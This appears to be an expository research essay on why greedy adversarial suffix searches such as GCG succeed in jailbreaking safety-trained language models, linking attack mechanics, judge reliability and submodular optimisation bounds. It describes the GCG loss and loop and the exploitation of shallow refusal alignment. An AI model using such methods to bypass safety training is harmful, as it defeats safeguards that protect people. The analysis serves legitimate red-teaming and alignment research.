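# What the success of greedy adversarial search reveals about the geometry of safety objectives

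## What is a greedy attack on a safety-trained model?

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-plays. A program can also create one by adding a short piece of text, called a suffix, to the unchanged request and adjusting the suffix until the model complies. The finished suffix often looks like gibberish.

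A program that searches for an attack is greedy if it always makes the single change that helps most at that moment. It does not plan ahead or check whether two changes that look useless separately would work well together. This kind of search fails badly on many problems, but it has often succeeded on safety-trained language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most famous example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

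### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

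Nearly all current models are transformers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, a transformer converts each token into a vector, the embedding, and this starts off a running vector at that token's position. Every layer reads from the running vector and adds its own output to it. At any depth, then, the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. This is the residual stream. A final matrix converts it into logits. (Researchers have since found directions in the stream that influence whether a model refuses.)

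The residual stream sums the outputs of layers, and each layer's output can depend non-linearly on all the tokens so far. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the combined effect of two suffix tokens equals the sum of their separate effects.

A model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text will answer harmful requests fairly readily. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions, and an automated judge rated 68.6% of the replies harmful. After pretraining, developers make the model safer by fine-tuning it on example replies, including refusals, and then usually applying reinforcement learning that rewards the replies people prefer. The safety-trained version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave no harmful replies on the same test, and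 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Those openings strongly affect whether the rest of the reply is harmful. Qi and colleagues took the base model, which had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because the model had learned from ordinary writing that text that opens with a refusal normally goes on refusing. Conversely, when the researchers forced safety-trained models to start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. They also compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained versions along harmful answers and found the biggest differences in the first few positions, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

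Safety training reaches no deeper partly because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people rarely write examples in which someone starts to comply and then refuses. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal is under way, the next tokens are nearly certain, which makes the gradient (the slope that training follows when it adjusts the weights) close to zero. Training therefore changes the later positions very little.

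Shallow alignment can be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. OpenAI has also moved away from yes-or-no refusal, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that scores the safety of the output itself and rewards partial, safe help. The idea that the first token determines whether the whole reply is safe describes a model trained this way less well than it describes Llama 2, and much of the published work on greedy attacks uses open-weight models like Llama 2.

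An attacker may only need to close such a model's refusal gap, which is the amount by which the top refusal-token logit exceeds the top compliance-token logit at the first position of the reply.

### The size of the search

Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the suffix has $L$ positions. Any token can go in any position, so there are $V^L$ possible suffixes. For $V = 100{,}000$ and $L = 20$, that is $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$. Testing them all at a billion per second would take $10^{91}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly either, because it moves in small steps and there is no token halfway between two others.

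Greedy search reduces the problem to a series of single-token choices, and it comes in two forms. *Greedy building* starts from an empty suffix and repeatedly adds the token that most improves the attack score, which is whatever number the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of a compliant opening. A 20-token suffix takes 20 rounds of 100,000 trials, or two million in all. *Greedy swapping* starts from a full-length suffix of filler and, in each round, makes the single-token replacement that most improves the attack score, keeping the length fixed. Each round has about two million possible replacements, so checking them all takes far more computation than building does, but swapping can revise earlier choices, which building can't.

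The distinction matters because the mathematical guarantees for greedy search mostly concern building a solution piece by piece, under a condition of diminishing returns, while GCG swaps tokens in an existing suffix. Descriptions of GCG sometimes blur this. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chosen token as "appended to the suffix", although its printed algorithm replaces one. BEAST, an attack that *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes alongside GCG, is closer to greedy building. It adds tokens on the right, but it keeps several of the best candidates at each step instead of one (a beam search), and it samples the new tokens from the model's own predictions.

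### How GCG works

The central technique predates today's chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed single characters in news stories to make a small network assign them the wrong topic. Testing every possible change exactly would have required running the network once per change. *HotFlip* instead estimated the effects of all the changes at once with a single backward pass, the calculation that normally supplies gradients for training.

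*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models to find out what they had learned, not to attack them. Its search used the gradient to shortlist replacements for one token of a prompt, ran the model on each, and kept the best. With a prompt found this way, RoBERTa, a language model of the time, sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 91% accuracy and no further training.

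Zou and colleagues turned the same machinery on safety training. They begin with a target, an opening sentence in which the model agrees and restates the request. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ the tokens of the target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss means a more probable compliant opening. The formula contains no harmful answer, so the attacker relies on a model that opens this way to carry on, and the forced-opening experiments of Qi and colleagues suggest that this is a reasonable expectation. The opening restates the request because a suffix could easily raise the probability of one agreeable word by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

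The program then repeats a short loop:

1. It runs one backward pass to estimate how the loss would change for every token at every suffix position.
2. It shortlists the most promising tokens for each position.
3. It draws a random sample of single-token swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each to get the true loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest true loss.

The estimate in step 1 is a straight-line approximation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write it as

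$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla \mathcal{L} \cdot (e_v - e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ that of the candidate. It takes the slope at the current token and assumes that the slope holds all the way to the new one. Over a long distance it can be badly wrong, hence the exact check in step 3.

GCG is slightly less greedy than its name suggests. It tests only a random sample of token swaps at each step, so it can miss the best one. The published algorithm also accepts the best swap in the sample even if that swap is worse than leaving the suffix unchanged, so the suffix can get worse before it improves.

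AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and looks for the best token there, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of trials per round, optimised a single suffix with each method on 25 requests, and then tried it on 100 new ones. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the GCG suffix worked on 84% of the new requests and the AutoPrompt suffix on 35%. Against Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with much weaker refusals, both reached 98%. A full run tested about 250,000 of the roughly $10^{100}$ possible suffixes.

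The loop needs gradients, so the attacker must have the model's weights, which is why most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Suffixes found on those models also worked on some closed models of 2023. Zou and colleagues succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% to Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds according to a stated judge. The rate depends heavily on which judge is used.

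The simplest test of whether an attack succeeded checks the reply against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints such a list, which includes "I'm sorry" but also "illegal" and "Hello!". The attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. The test can therefore miss a harmful answer because it uses the word "illegal", and can count a page of nonsense as a success.

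*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on 50 requests and scored the replies with a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It also scored replies to the same requests without the attack.

| Model | Input | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
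|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | no attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B | GCG | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | no attack | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | no attack | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GCG | 74% | 24% | 28% |

On Vicuna, the success rate is 90% when scored by the phrase list and about a third when scored by the other judges. Vicuna also answers many of these requests with no suffix, so GCG added only 10 percentage points when scored by the language-model judge, compared with 18 on Llama 2. With 50 requests and a single run, small differences in the table mean little.

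More tries can also raise the measured success rate, because researchers often count an attack as successful if any one of several replies succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each unaltered request 100 times, the language-model judge marked at least one reply as successful for half of the requests.

A reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be harmless. Xu and colleagues note that a model may produce the compliant opening and then refuse, or continue with something innocuous. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found a more surprising cause: jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Its scoring method therefore measures the quality of the answer as well as the model's willingness to give one.

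Stricter judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested several against 596 human-labelled replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies, some of them from GCG attacks, that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. They rated only 1,437 of them harmful, and on a balanced subset four other judges did barely better than chance. This is a hard test because the sample left out plain refusals, but attack papers count replies flagged this way as successes. Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. In one case from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a rule-based judge put an attack's success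 rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

GCG succeeds less often than the headline figures suggest, and its success rate varies widely between models. With GPT-4o as judge, Tan and colleagues measured success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Scoring with a phrase list instead gave 93.3% and 68.7% on the first two. They attribute the decline to model size, but the three models differ in many other ways. The team also kept the search small to save computing time, so 4.0% is better read as the result of a limited search than as the most GCG could achieve.

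### Why the success is puzzling

Even the lower figures need explaining, because a greedy search can miss tokens that only work together. Suppose that tokens A and B do nothing for the attack score on their own but raise it by 10 together, while token C raises it by 1. A greedy search picks C, since adding A or B alone brings no improvement. If refusal worked like a combination lock, where two correct digits out of three give no sign of progress, a search that changes one token at a time would have nothing to guide it, and a quarter of a million tries in a space of $10^{100}$ would fail. Yet these searches succeed on several models. This suggests that token effects combine in some orderly way, perhaps by roughly adding up, so that a series of small improvements leads to a working suffix.

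That inference may be too quick, because working suffixes could be so common that even a poor search finds one. Greedy search also doesn't do well on every related problem. In the HotFlip experiments, beam search beat greedy search, especially when the attackers wanted the classifier to be confidently wrong. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to look for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, and found that the outcome depended heavily on the starting text. Runs often got stuck where no single swap helped, although better texts existed. However, they wanted the strongest activation they could get, whereas a jailbreaker needs only a suffix that is good enough.

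## When is greedy selection provably close to the best choice?

In the 1970s, mathematicians studying problems such as where to open a limited number of warehouses worked out when a greedy search is guaranteed to come close to the best choice. Their central result covers scores with diminishing returns, where an item never becomes more useful as the collection around it grows. On such a score, a greedy search always reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result, and that fraction rises towards 100% as the score gets closer to adding up the items' separate values. If token effects on refusal had diminishing returns, the success of greedy attacks would be much less puzzling. Applying the theorems to text takes some care, though, because tokens have an order, two tokens cannot share a position, and a bad token can make a suffix worse.

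### Scores on sets

A set function $f$ gives a number to every subset of some finite collection of items. For now, let the items be tokens and let $f(S)$ be the attack score of a suffix made from the tokens in $S$, ignoring their order. The marginal gain of a token $u$ is the change it makes to the score when the tokens in $S$ are already there:

$$f(u \mid S) = f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S).$$

A function is monotone if adding an item never lowers the score. If token A scores 3 alone but A and B together score 2, the function is not monotone.

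The remaining definitions concern how a token's marginal gain changes as the set grows. A function is submodular if, for every set $S$ inside a larger set $T$ and every item $u$ outside $T$,

$$f(u \mid S) \ge f(u \mid T).$$

It is supermodular if the inequality always runs the other way, and additive (or modular) if the two sides are always equal. The score of a set is then the sum of a fixed weight for each item, plus whatever the empty set scores. With two tokens and an empty suffix that scores 0, the possibilities look like this:

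| | A alone | B alone | A and B | B's gain once A is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Submodular | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Supermodular | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

One function can mix all of these. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives the example of what people would pay for drinks in the morning. Coffee and tea are substitutes, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate prices. Milk and coffee are worth more together than apart. The values of lemon and milk add up when there is no tea, but with tea the two become substitutes, because nobody wants both in the same cup. The function as a whole is therefore not submodular, supermodular or additive. Similarly, two tokens whose measured effects add up in one context may interact in another.

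### Why diminishing returns help a greedy search

Suppose a searcher may choose any $k$ items, the score is monotone and submodular, and the empty set scores 0. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection then reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2017) gives a clear version of the proof, which is short. Let $O$ be a best set of $k$ items and $S_i$ the greedy set after $i$ picks.

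1. Combine the two sets. Because $f$ is monotone, the extra items cannot hurt, so $f(O) \le f(O \cup S_i)$.
2. Start from $S_i$ and add the items of $O$ one at a time. Because $f$ is submodular, each item gains no more than it would have gained on top of $S_i$ alone. Therefore
$$f(O \cup S_i) - f(S_i) \le \sum_{o \in O} f(o \mid S_i).$$
3. The greedy rule takes the item with the largest marginal gain, and every item of $O$ was available to it. None of the $k$ terms in the sum can exceed the gain from the next greedy pick, $f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)$.
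4. Together, these give
$$f(O) - f(S_i) \le k\,[f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)].$$
Each pick therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining distance to the best score, and what remains is at most $(1 - 1/k)$ times what there was before.
5. The distance starts at $f(O)$, because the empty set scores 0. After $k$ picks it is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k f(O)$, which is less than $f(O)/e$.

Hence

$$f(S_k) \ge \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] f(O) > \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) f(O).$$

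Step 2 fails for the combination lock, where tokens A and B are worth 10 together and nothing separately. When the search begins, the left-hand side is 10 and the right-hand side is 0.

A small example shows the worst case. Sensor A covers rooms 1 and 2, sensor B covers rooms 3 and 4, and sensor C covers rooms 1 and 3. The score is the number of rooms covered, which has diminishing returns because a new sensor may cover rooms that are already covered. With two sensors to place, the best choice is A and B, which cover all four rooms. Each sensor alone covers two rooms, so a greedy search might pick C first, and then either A or B adds only one room. The search then covers three of the four rooms, exactly the 75% that the formula guarantees for $k = 2$.

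The guarantee improves quickly if the greedy search gets extra picks. It follows from step 4 that a search making $\ell$ picks reaches at least $1 - e^{-\ell/k}$ of the best score available with $k$ items, which is over 99% when $\ell = 5k$. An attacker who can use a longer suffix than necessary has these extra picks.

When returns diminish, more thorough searches improve little on greedy's worst-case guarantee, because no combination of items is worth more than the sum of their separate values. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) showed that no method with a comparable number of computations can guarantee more than a search that tries every possible starting set of $q$ items and completes each one greedily. When choosing 20 items, plain greedy guarantees 64.2% of the best possible value. Trying every possible first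 item raises this only to 66.0%, and multiplies the work by roughly the number of candidate items. Choosing the best pair at each step guarantees 65.1%.

A greedy search also doesn't have to examine every candidate. Buchbinder and Feldman describe a version that draws a new random sample each round and picks the best item in it. A sample of about $(n/k)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ out of $n$ items lowers the average guarantee by only $\varepsilon$. With 100,000 items, 20 picks and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 11,500 trials per round instead of 100,000. The theorem doesn't cover GCG, which swaps tokens instead of adding them, but it shows that random sampling need not make a greedy search much worse.

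Monotonicity looks like the least safe assumption for text. Buchbinder and Feldman give an example of how greedy selection can fail without it. Each item is worth 1, except for a bait item, and any set containing the bait scores exactly 2. This function is submodular, but greedy selection picks the bait item first, since 2 beats 1, and stays at 2 however many items it adds. The best set of 20 scores 20. A token that gave a quick improvement but made the rest of the suffix useless would have the same effect. Swapping can help, because replacing the bait once the other 19 items are in place raises the score from 2 to 20.

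### One token per position

The theorem applies to sets, but a suffix is a sequence. The usual fix is to make each item a pair of a token and a position, such as "this token in position 7". A suffix of 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens give two million pairs. A set of these pairs describes a suffix as long as no two of them use the same position.

This rule makes the allowed sets a partition matroid. A matroid is a family of allowed sets in which every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and whenever one allowed set is larger than another, some item from the larger can be added to the smaller to give another allowed set. Suffixes have the first property because emptying a position never breaks the rule. They have the second because a partial suffix that fills more positions than another must fill some position the other leaves empty, and the token in that position can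 be added to the other.

The 63% proof breaks at step 3, which assumed that every item of the best set was still available. Now the greedy search may have filled the position that one of those items needs. The guarantee for plain greedy falls to one half, as Liu, Chong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies*, crediting another 1978 paper by the same three mathematicians. The argument for text takes one line. Let $A$ be the greedy suffix, with pair $a_i$ in position $i$, let $o_i$ be the best suffix's pair for that position, and let $A_{<i}$ be what the greedy search had chosen just before it filled position $i$. Then

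$$f(O) \le f(O \cup A) \le f(A) + \sum_i f(o_i \mid A) \le f(A) + \sum_i f(o_i \mid A_{<i}) \le f(A) + \sum_i f(a_i \mid A_{<i}) = 2f(A).$$

The first inequality follows from monotonicity, and the next two follow from submodularity. The last holds because position $i$ was still empty when the greedy search chose $a_i$, so $o_i$ was also available and its gain could not have been larger. The greedy gains add up to $f(A)$. The argument works whether the search fills positions from left to right or picks the best position at each step.

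Buchbinder and Feldman's example of dividing goods between two buyers shows that one half is the true worst case. In terms of tokens, suppose that token X is worth 1 if it appears anywhere, with nothing extra for a repeat, while token Y is worth 1 only in position 1. A greedy search may first put X in position 1, after which no token in position 2 can raise the score. It scores 1, while "Y X" scores 2. A more elaborate method that builds up fractional choices and rounds them at the end restores the 63% guarantee, but none of the attacks described so far works that way.

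Greedy swapping has a similar guarantee. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that fool text classifiers by replacing words with near-synonyms. The search inserts, removes or exchanges one replacement at a time and stops when no single change helps. Liu, Lu and colleagues show that if the score is submodular and at least one word has more than two possible replacements, the search stops with at least half the best score. They also claim that plain greedy building guarantees the full 63% on this problem, but the X and Y example is a counterexample.

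GCG stops when it reaches its compute limit, possibly well before it runs out of helpful swaps, so even a submodular score would not strictly give it the one-half guarantee. Liu, Lu and colleagues also have a bound for scores that are not submodular, but it weakens quickly. It subtracts the worst violation of diminishing returns by any pair of items, multiplied by a number that grows with the size of the search. For two million pairs and 20 positions, the multiplier is about 40 million. A violation of one ten-millionth would then lower the bound by 4, although the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

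The one-line proof is also easy to misapply, because the set $O \cup A$ may put two different tokens in the same position, and no such text exists. The proof therefore needs to extend the score to these impossible sets while keeping it monotone and submodular. One natural extension gives each impossible set the score of the best ordinary suffix it contains. This is always monotone but need not be submodular, and Liu, Chong and colleagues note that some well-behaved scores on allowed sets have no well-behaved extension to all sets.

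Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, avoid this problem by treating positions alone as the items. Their $f(S)$ is the highest probability of the attacker's chosen label that can be reached by rewriting only the words in positions $S$. The attacker can always leave a word unchanged, so adding a position never lowers the score, and $f$ is monotone. The only constraint is a limit on the number of positions, so if $f$ is also submodular, the full 63% guarantee applies to greedy selection. But with ten positions in $S$ and five options for each, finding $f(S)$ exactly means comparing nearly ten million texts, so a practical search takes shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover.

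Other theorems apply directly to sequences. Liu, Chong and colleagues describe a 2008 result of Streeter and Golovin that gives the 63% guarantee to a search that always adds the best next item at the end. It requires that adding an item to the end of a sequence raises the score by no more than adding it to the end of any shorter opening of that sequence. Adding items to the end must never lower the score, and neither must adding them to the front. This last condition is hard for text to meet, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of what follows. The proof needs only a weaker version of it, that putting the greedy search's partial sequence in front of the best sequence doesn't lower the best sequence's score, but someone would still have to check that for a language model.

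### Reaching a threshold

An attacker may only need to close the refusal gap, so the relevant question may be how many tokens longer the suffix found by greedy search is than the shortest one that would work.

Wolsey showed in 1982 that if the score is monotone, submodular and takes whole-number values, greedy selection reaches a target score of $Q$ with at most $1 + \ln Q$ times the minimum number of items. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) notes that even for the special case of covering a set of elements with as few subsets as possible, no efficient method can do much better than $\ln Q$ unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

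Attack scores are not whole numbers, and that causes a problem. Greedy gains can become ever smaller just short of the target, so the search may need arbitrarily many more items than the best set. Goyal, Bonchi and colleagues (2010), in *Approximation Analysis of Influence Spread in Social Networks*, met this difficulty when they asked how few people a marketing campaign has to recruit for its message to reach a given audience. Their solution is to accept a small shortfall. If the target is $\eta$ and the search may stop at $\eta - \varepsilon$, greedy building needs at most

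$$1 + \ln(\eta/\varepsilon)$$

times the fewest items that reach the full target.

Suppose the refusal gap is 6 logits and some set of five tokens would close it. If a shortfall of 0.1 logits is allowed, the factor is $1 + \ln 60 \approx 5.1$, so 25 greedy tokens would be enough, provided that the reduction in the gap is monotone and submodular and the attacker is free to lengthen the suffix. The logarithm and the 63% both arise because each pick removes a fixed share of what remains.

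If $f$ is monotone and submodular, then so is the smaller of $f$ and a fixed cap, so this theory also covers scores that stop increasing once they reach a target. The smaller of two different submodular scores need not be submodular, so the theory may not apply to a model in which an attack has to get past several separate checks.

### How the guarantee improves near additivity

A guarantee of one half or 63% would not be an impressive explanation of greedy attacks. Both figures cover the worst submodular function anyone could construct, however, and the guarantee is better when items interact only weakly. The standard measure of this is curvature,

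$$c = \max_u \left[ 1 - \frac{f(u \mid \text{all other items})}{f(u \mid \varnothing)} \right],$$

where the maximum runs over items that have some value on their own. A curvature of 0.2 means that every item keeps at least 80% of its solo value even when all the others are present. Zero means that the function is additive. At a curvature of 1, some item becomes worthless once the others are there. Liu, Chong and colleagues give the resulting bounds, which go back to Conforti and Cornuéjols in 1984:

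| Curvature $c$ | Any $k$ items: $(1 - e^{-c})/c$ | One token per position: $1/(1 + c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.906 | 0.833 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 1 |

Curvature is a demanding measure for text. "All other items" means the other 1,999,999 pairs, most of which clash with one another, and a single pair can push $c$ up to 1. Liu, Chong and colleagues describe a partial curvature that uses only allowed sets. In their small example of assigning a task to two out of four workers, the curvature falls from 0.992 to 0.9 under this definition, which raises the guarantee from 75.2% to 77.5%. The improved bound applies only if the objective function can be suitably extended to the sets that aren't allowed.

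A different number is needed when returns do not always diminish. The submodularity ratio is the largest $g$ for which

$$\sum_{u \in U \setminus S} f(u \mid S) \ge g \,[f(S \cup U) - f(S)]$$

holds for all sets $S$ and $U$. The left-hand side adds up what the items of $U$ would gain separately, and the bracket on the right is what they gain together. A ratio of 1 means that the function is submodular. At $g = 0.5$, the separate gains always account for at least half of the joint gain. For a monotone score with a limit on the number of items, greedy building then guarantees $1 - e^{-g}$ of the best score, a result of Das and Kempe from 2011. That is 39.3% at $g = 0.5$. For the combination lock, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 10, so $g = 0$ and the guarantee vanishes.

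Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, combine the two measures. They extend curvature to functions that are not submodular and prove that greedy building reaches at least

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(1 - e^{-cg}\right)$$

of the best score. They also construct functions for which greedy does no better than the exact form of the bound at a given number of items, so no stronger guarantee can follow from $c$ and $g$ alone. With $c = 0.2$ and $g = 0.9$ the formula gives 82%. As $c$ approaches 0 the bound approaches $g$. Curvature in this extended sense is 0 exactly when the function is supermodular, so a greedy search can have a good guarantee even when returns increase, as long as the separate gains reveal most of the joint gain. When $c = 0$ and $g = 1$ the function is both supermodular and submodular, which makes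 it additive, and the guarantee is 100%.

The proof uses the inequality for $g$ only at the sets the greedy search passes through. Bian and colleagues therefore define a greedy version of the ratio, which is never lower than the original and may be much higher. Strong interactions between tokens do not lower this version if they occur only in parts of the search space that the search never reaches.

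In the purely additive case, the score of a suffix with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ is

$$f(t_1, \dots, t_L) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i(t_i),$$

where $w_i(t)$ is the fixed contribution of token $t$ in position $i$. The best token for position 7 is then the same whatever the other positions contain. A single pass that visits each position once and swaps in its best token finds the best suffix of all. Two million trials would settle a search over $10^{100}$ possibilities.

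This doesn't require monotonicity, and it still holds approximately when the sum is slightly off. If the true score never differs from the sum by more than $\varepsilon$, the suffix that maximises the sum scores within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. For example, if interactions between tokens never shift the refusal gap by more than half a logit in total, the suffix with the best sum reduces the gap to within one logit of the lowest possible value.

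GCG's gradient estimate is additive because it uses a straight-line approximation that assigns each possible swap a fixed effect. Lei and colleagues prove that the attack problem is easy to solve exactly when such an approximation replaces the real classifier. Without it, the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient exact method that works for every classifier. If the approximation were exact for a language model, a single backward pass would be enough to find the best suffix. But the approximation is often poor even for small classifiers, partly because common building blocks of neural networks have kinks where the slope changes abruptly, as Lei and colleagues point out.

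### The same tokens on different scales

Whether a score has diminishing returns depends on its units. Suppose the refusal gap is 6 logits and each of three adversarial tokens closes it by 2. If the model chooses only between one refusal token and one compliance token, the probability of compliance is $1/(1 + e^{\text{gap}})$.

| Tokens added | Refusal gap | Log-probability of compliance | Probability of compliance |
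|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −6.00 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 4 | −4.02 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

The tokens' effects on the gap are exactly additive. They raise the log-probability, which GCG's loss uses, by 1.98, 1.89 and 1.43, so returns diminish. They raise the probability itself by about 0.016, 0.10 and 0.38, so returns increase. Two more tokens of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.88 and then 0.98, so returns eventually diminish on this scale too.

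A greedy search makes the same choices under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, because it always picks the highest-scoring candidate. A gradient shortlist also stays the same under a smooth increasing transformation, which multiplies all the slopes at a given suffix by the same positive number. The search therefore behaves the same whether the score is written as a logit difference or a probability, but submodularity, curvature and the submodularity ratio all depend on that choice.

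Anyone explaining the success of greedy selection can therefore choose the scale. If the score is nearly additive in logits, the guarantee holds in logits, even if the same data show increasing returns in probability. A violation of diminishing returns in probability therefore does not show a violation in logits.

However, the percentage guarantee applies only on the chosen scale and can mean much less on another. Suppose the best available suffix closes the whole 6-logit gap, bringing compliance to 50%. A greedy suffix that achieves 63% of that reduction leaves a gap of 2.2 logits and a compliance probability of about 10%. With the one-half guarantee, the gap is 3 logits and the probability is 5%. The theorems also compare greedy search only with the best available suffix, so a near-best suffix is no use to the attacker if no suffix of the permitted length comes near to closing the gap.

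Some interactions can't be removed by rescaling the score. In the combination lock, A alone and B alone each score the same as selecting nothing, while the pair scores more. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves these ties and the pair's higher score, so none can give the lock diminishing returns.

### Why greedy success does not prove submodularity

All the theorems assume a property of the score and derive how well greedy search performs. The success of greedy search doesn't imply that the score has that property, as the three-token example shows. The probability of compliance has increasing returns up to 0.5, yet greedy building picks the best tokens because it makes the same choices as it would on the additive logit scale. Similarly, squaring an additive score with positive weights makes it supermodular, but greedy is still optimal.

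Greedy methods also do well on practical problems where diminishing returns do not hold and no simple rescaling explains the success. Bian and colleagues studied how to choose experiments that best reduce uncertainty about unknown quantities. The standard score for this is not submodular in general, but greedy selection found sets about as good as those from another optimisation method and was usually around a hundred times faster. As Liu, Chong and colleagues also point out, the worst-case bounds understate how well greedy selection does on typical problems.

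Attacks on text classifiers provide the most direct evidence. Liu, Lu and colleagues tested whether the attack score was submodular on 100 examples from each of three collections of news items and film reviews. It was submodular for only one of the 300 examples, a film review. All 100 examples from the news collection failed the test, but a simple greedy method that ranked the words by importance and replaced them one by one still fooled the classifier on 81.5% of the news items it attacked. The search that could also undo and exchange replacements fooled it on 87.5%.

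The test was strict because a single violation, however small, is enough to fail it. The scores were also probabilities, which can show increasing returns even when the logits are exactly additive. Some of those 299 scores may therefore have been close to submodular, or even close to additive on another scale. But the attack success rate was high even though almost none of the scores were exactly submodular, so GCG's success alone cannot show that refusal has diminishing returns.

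## For which models has diminishing returns been proved or refuted?

The news classifier that failed all 100 of those submodularity tests was a convolutional network that takes whole words as input. Two years earlier, Lei and colleagues had published proofs that a simplified network of the same kind and a very small recurrent network have diminishing returns. Real classifiers rarely meet the conditions of these proofs, and the proof for the convolutional network has a gap. But the proofs identify two mechanisms that produce diminishing returns, which helps in judging whether a transformer is likely to have the same property.

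### Why the general attack problem is hard

To show that finding the best attack is NP-hard, Lei and colleagues turn a known hard problem, subset sum, into an attack on a classifier. Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target $W$. Let each word's embedding be one of the numbers, $s_i$, and let its replacement have an embedding of zero. The classifier adds up the embeddings, and its score is higher the closer the total is to the target:

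$$C = -\Big(\sum_{i \text{ unchanged}} s_i - W\Big)^2.$$

The best possible score is 0 exactly when some of the numbers add up to $W$, so a fast method for finding the best attack would also solve subset sum.

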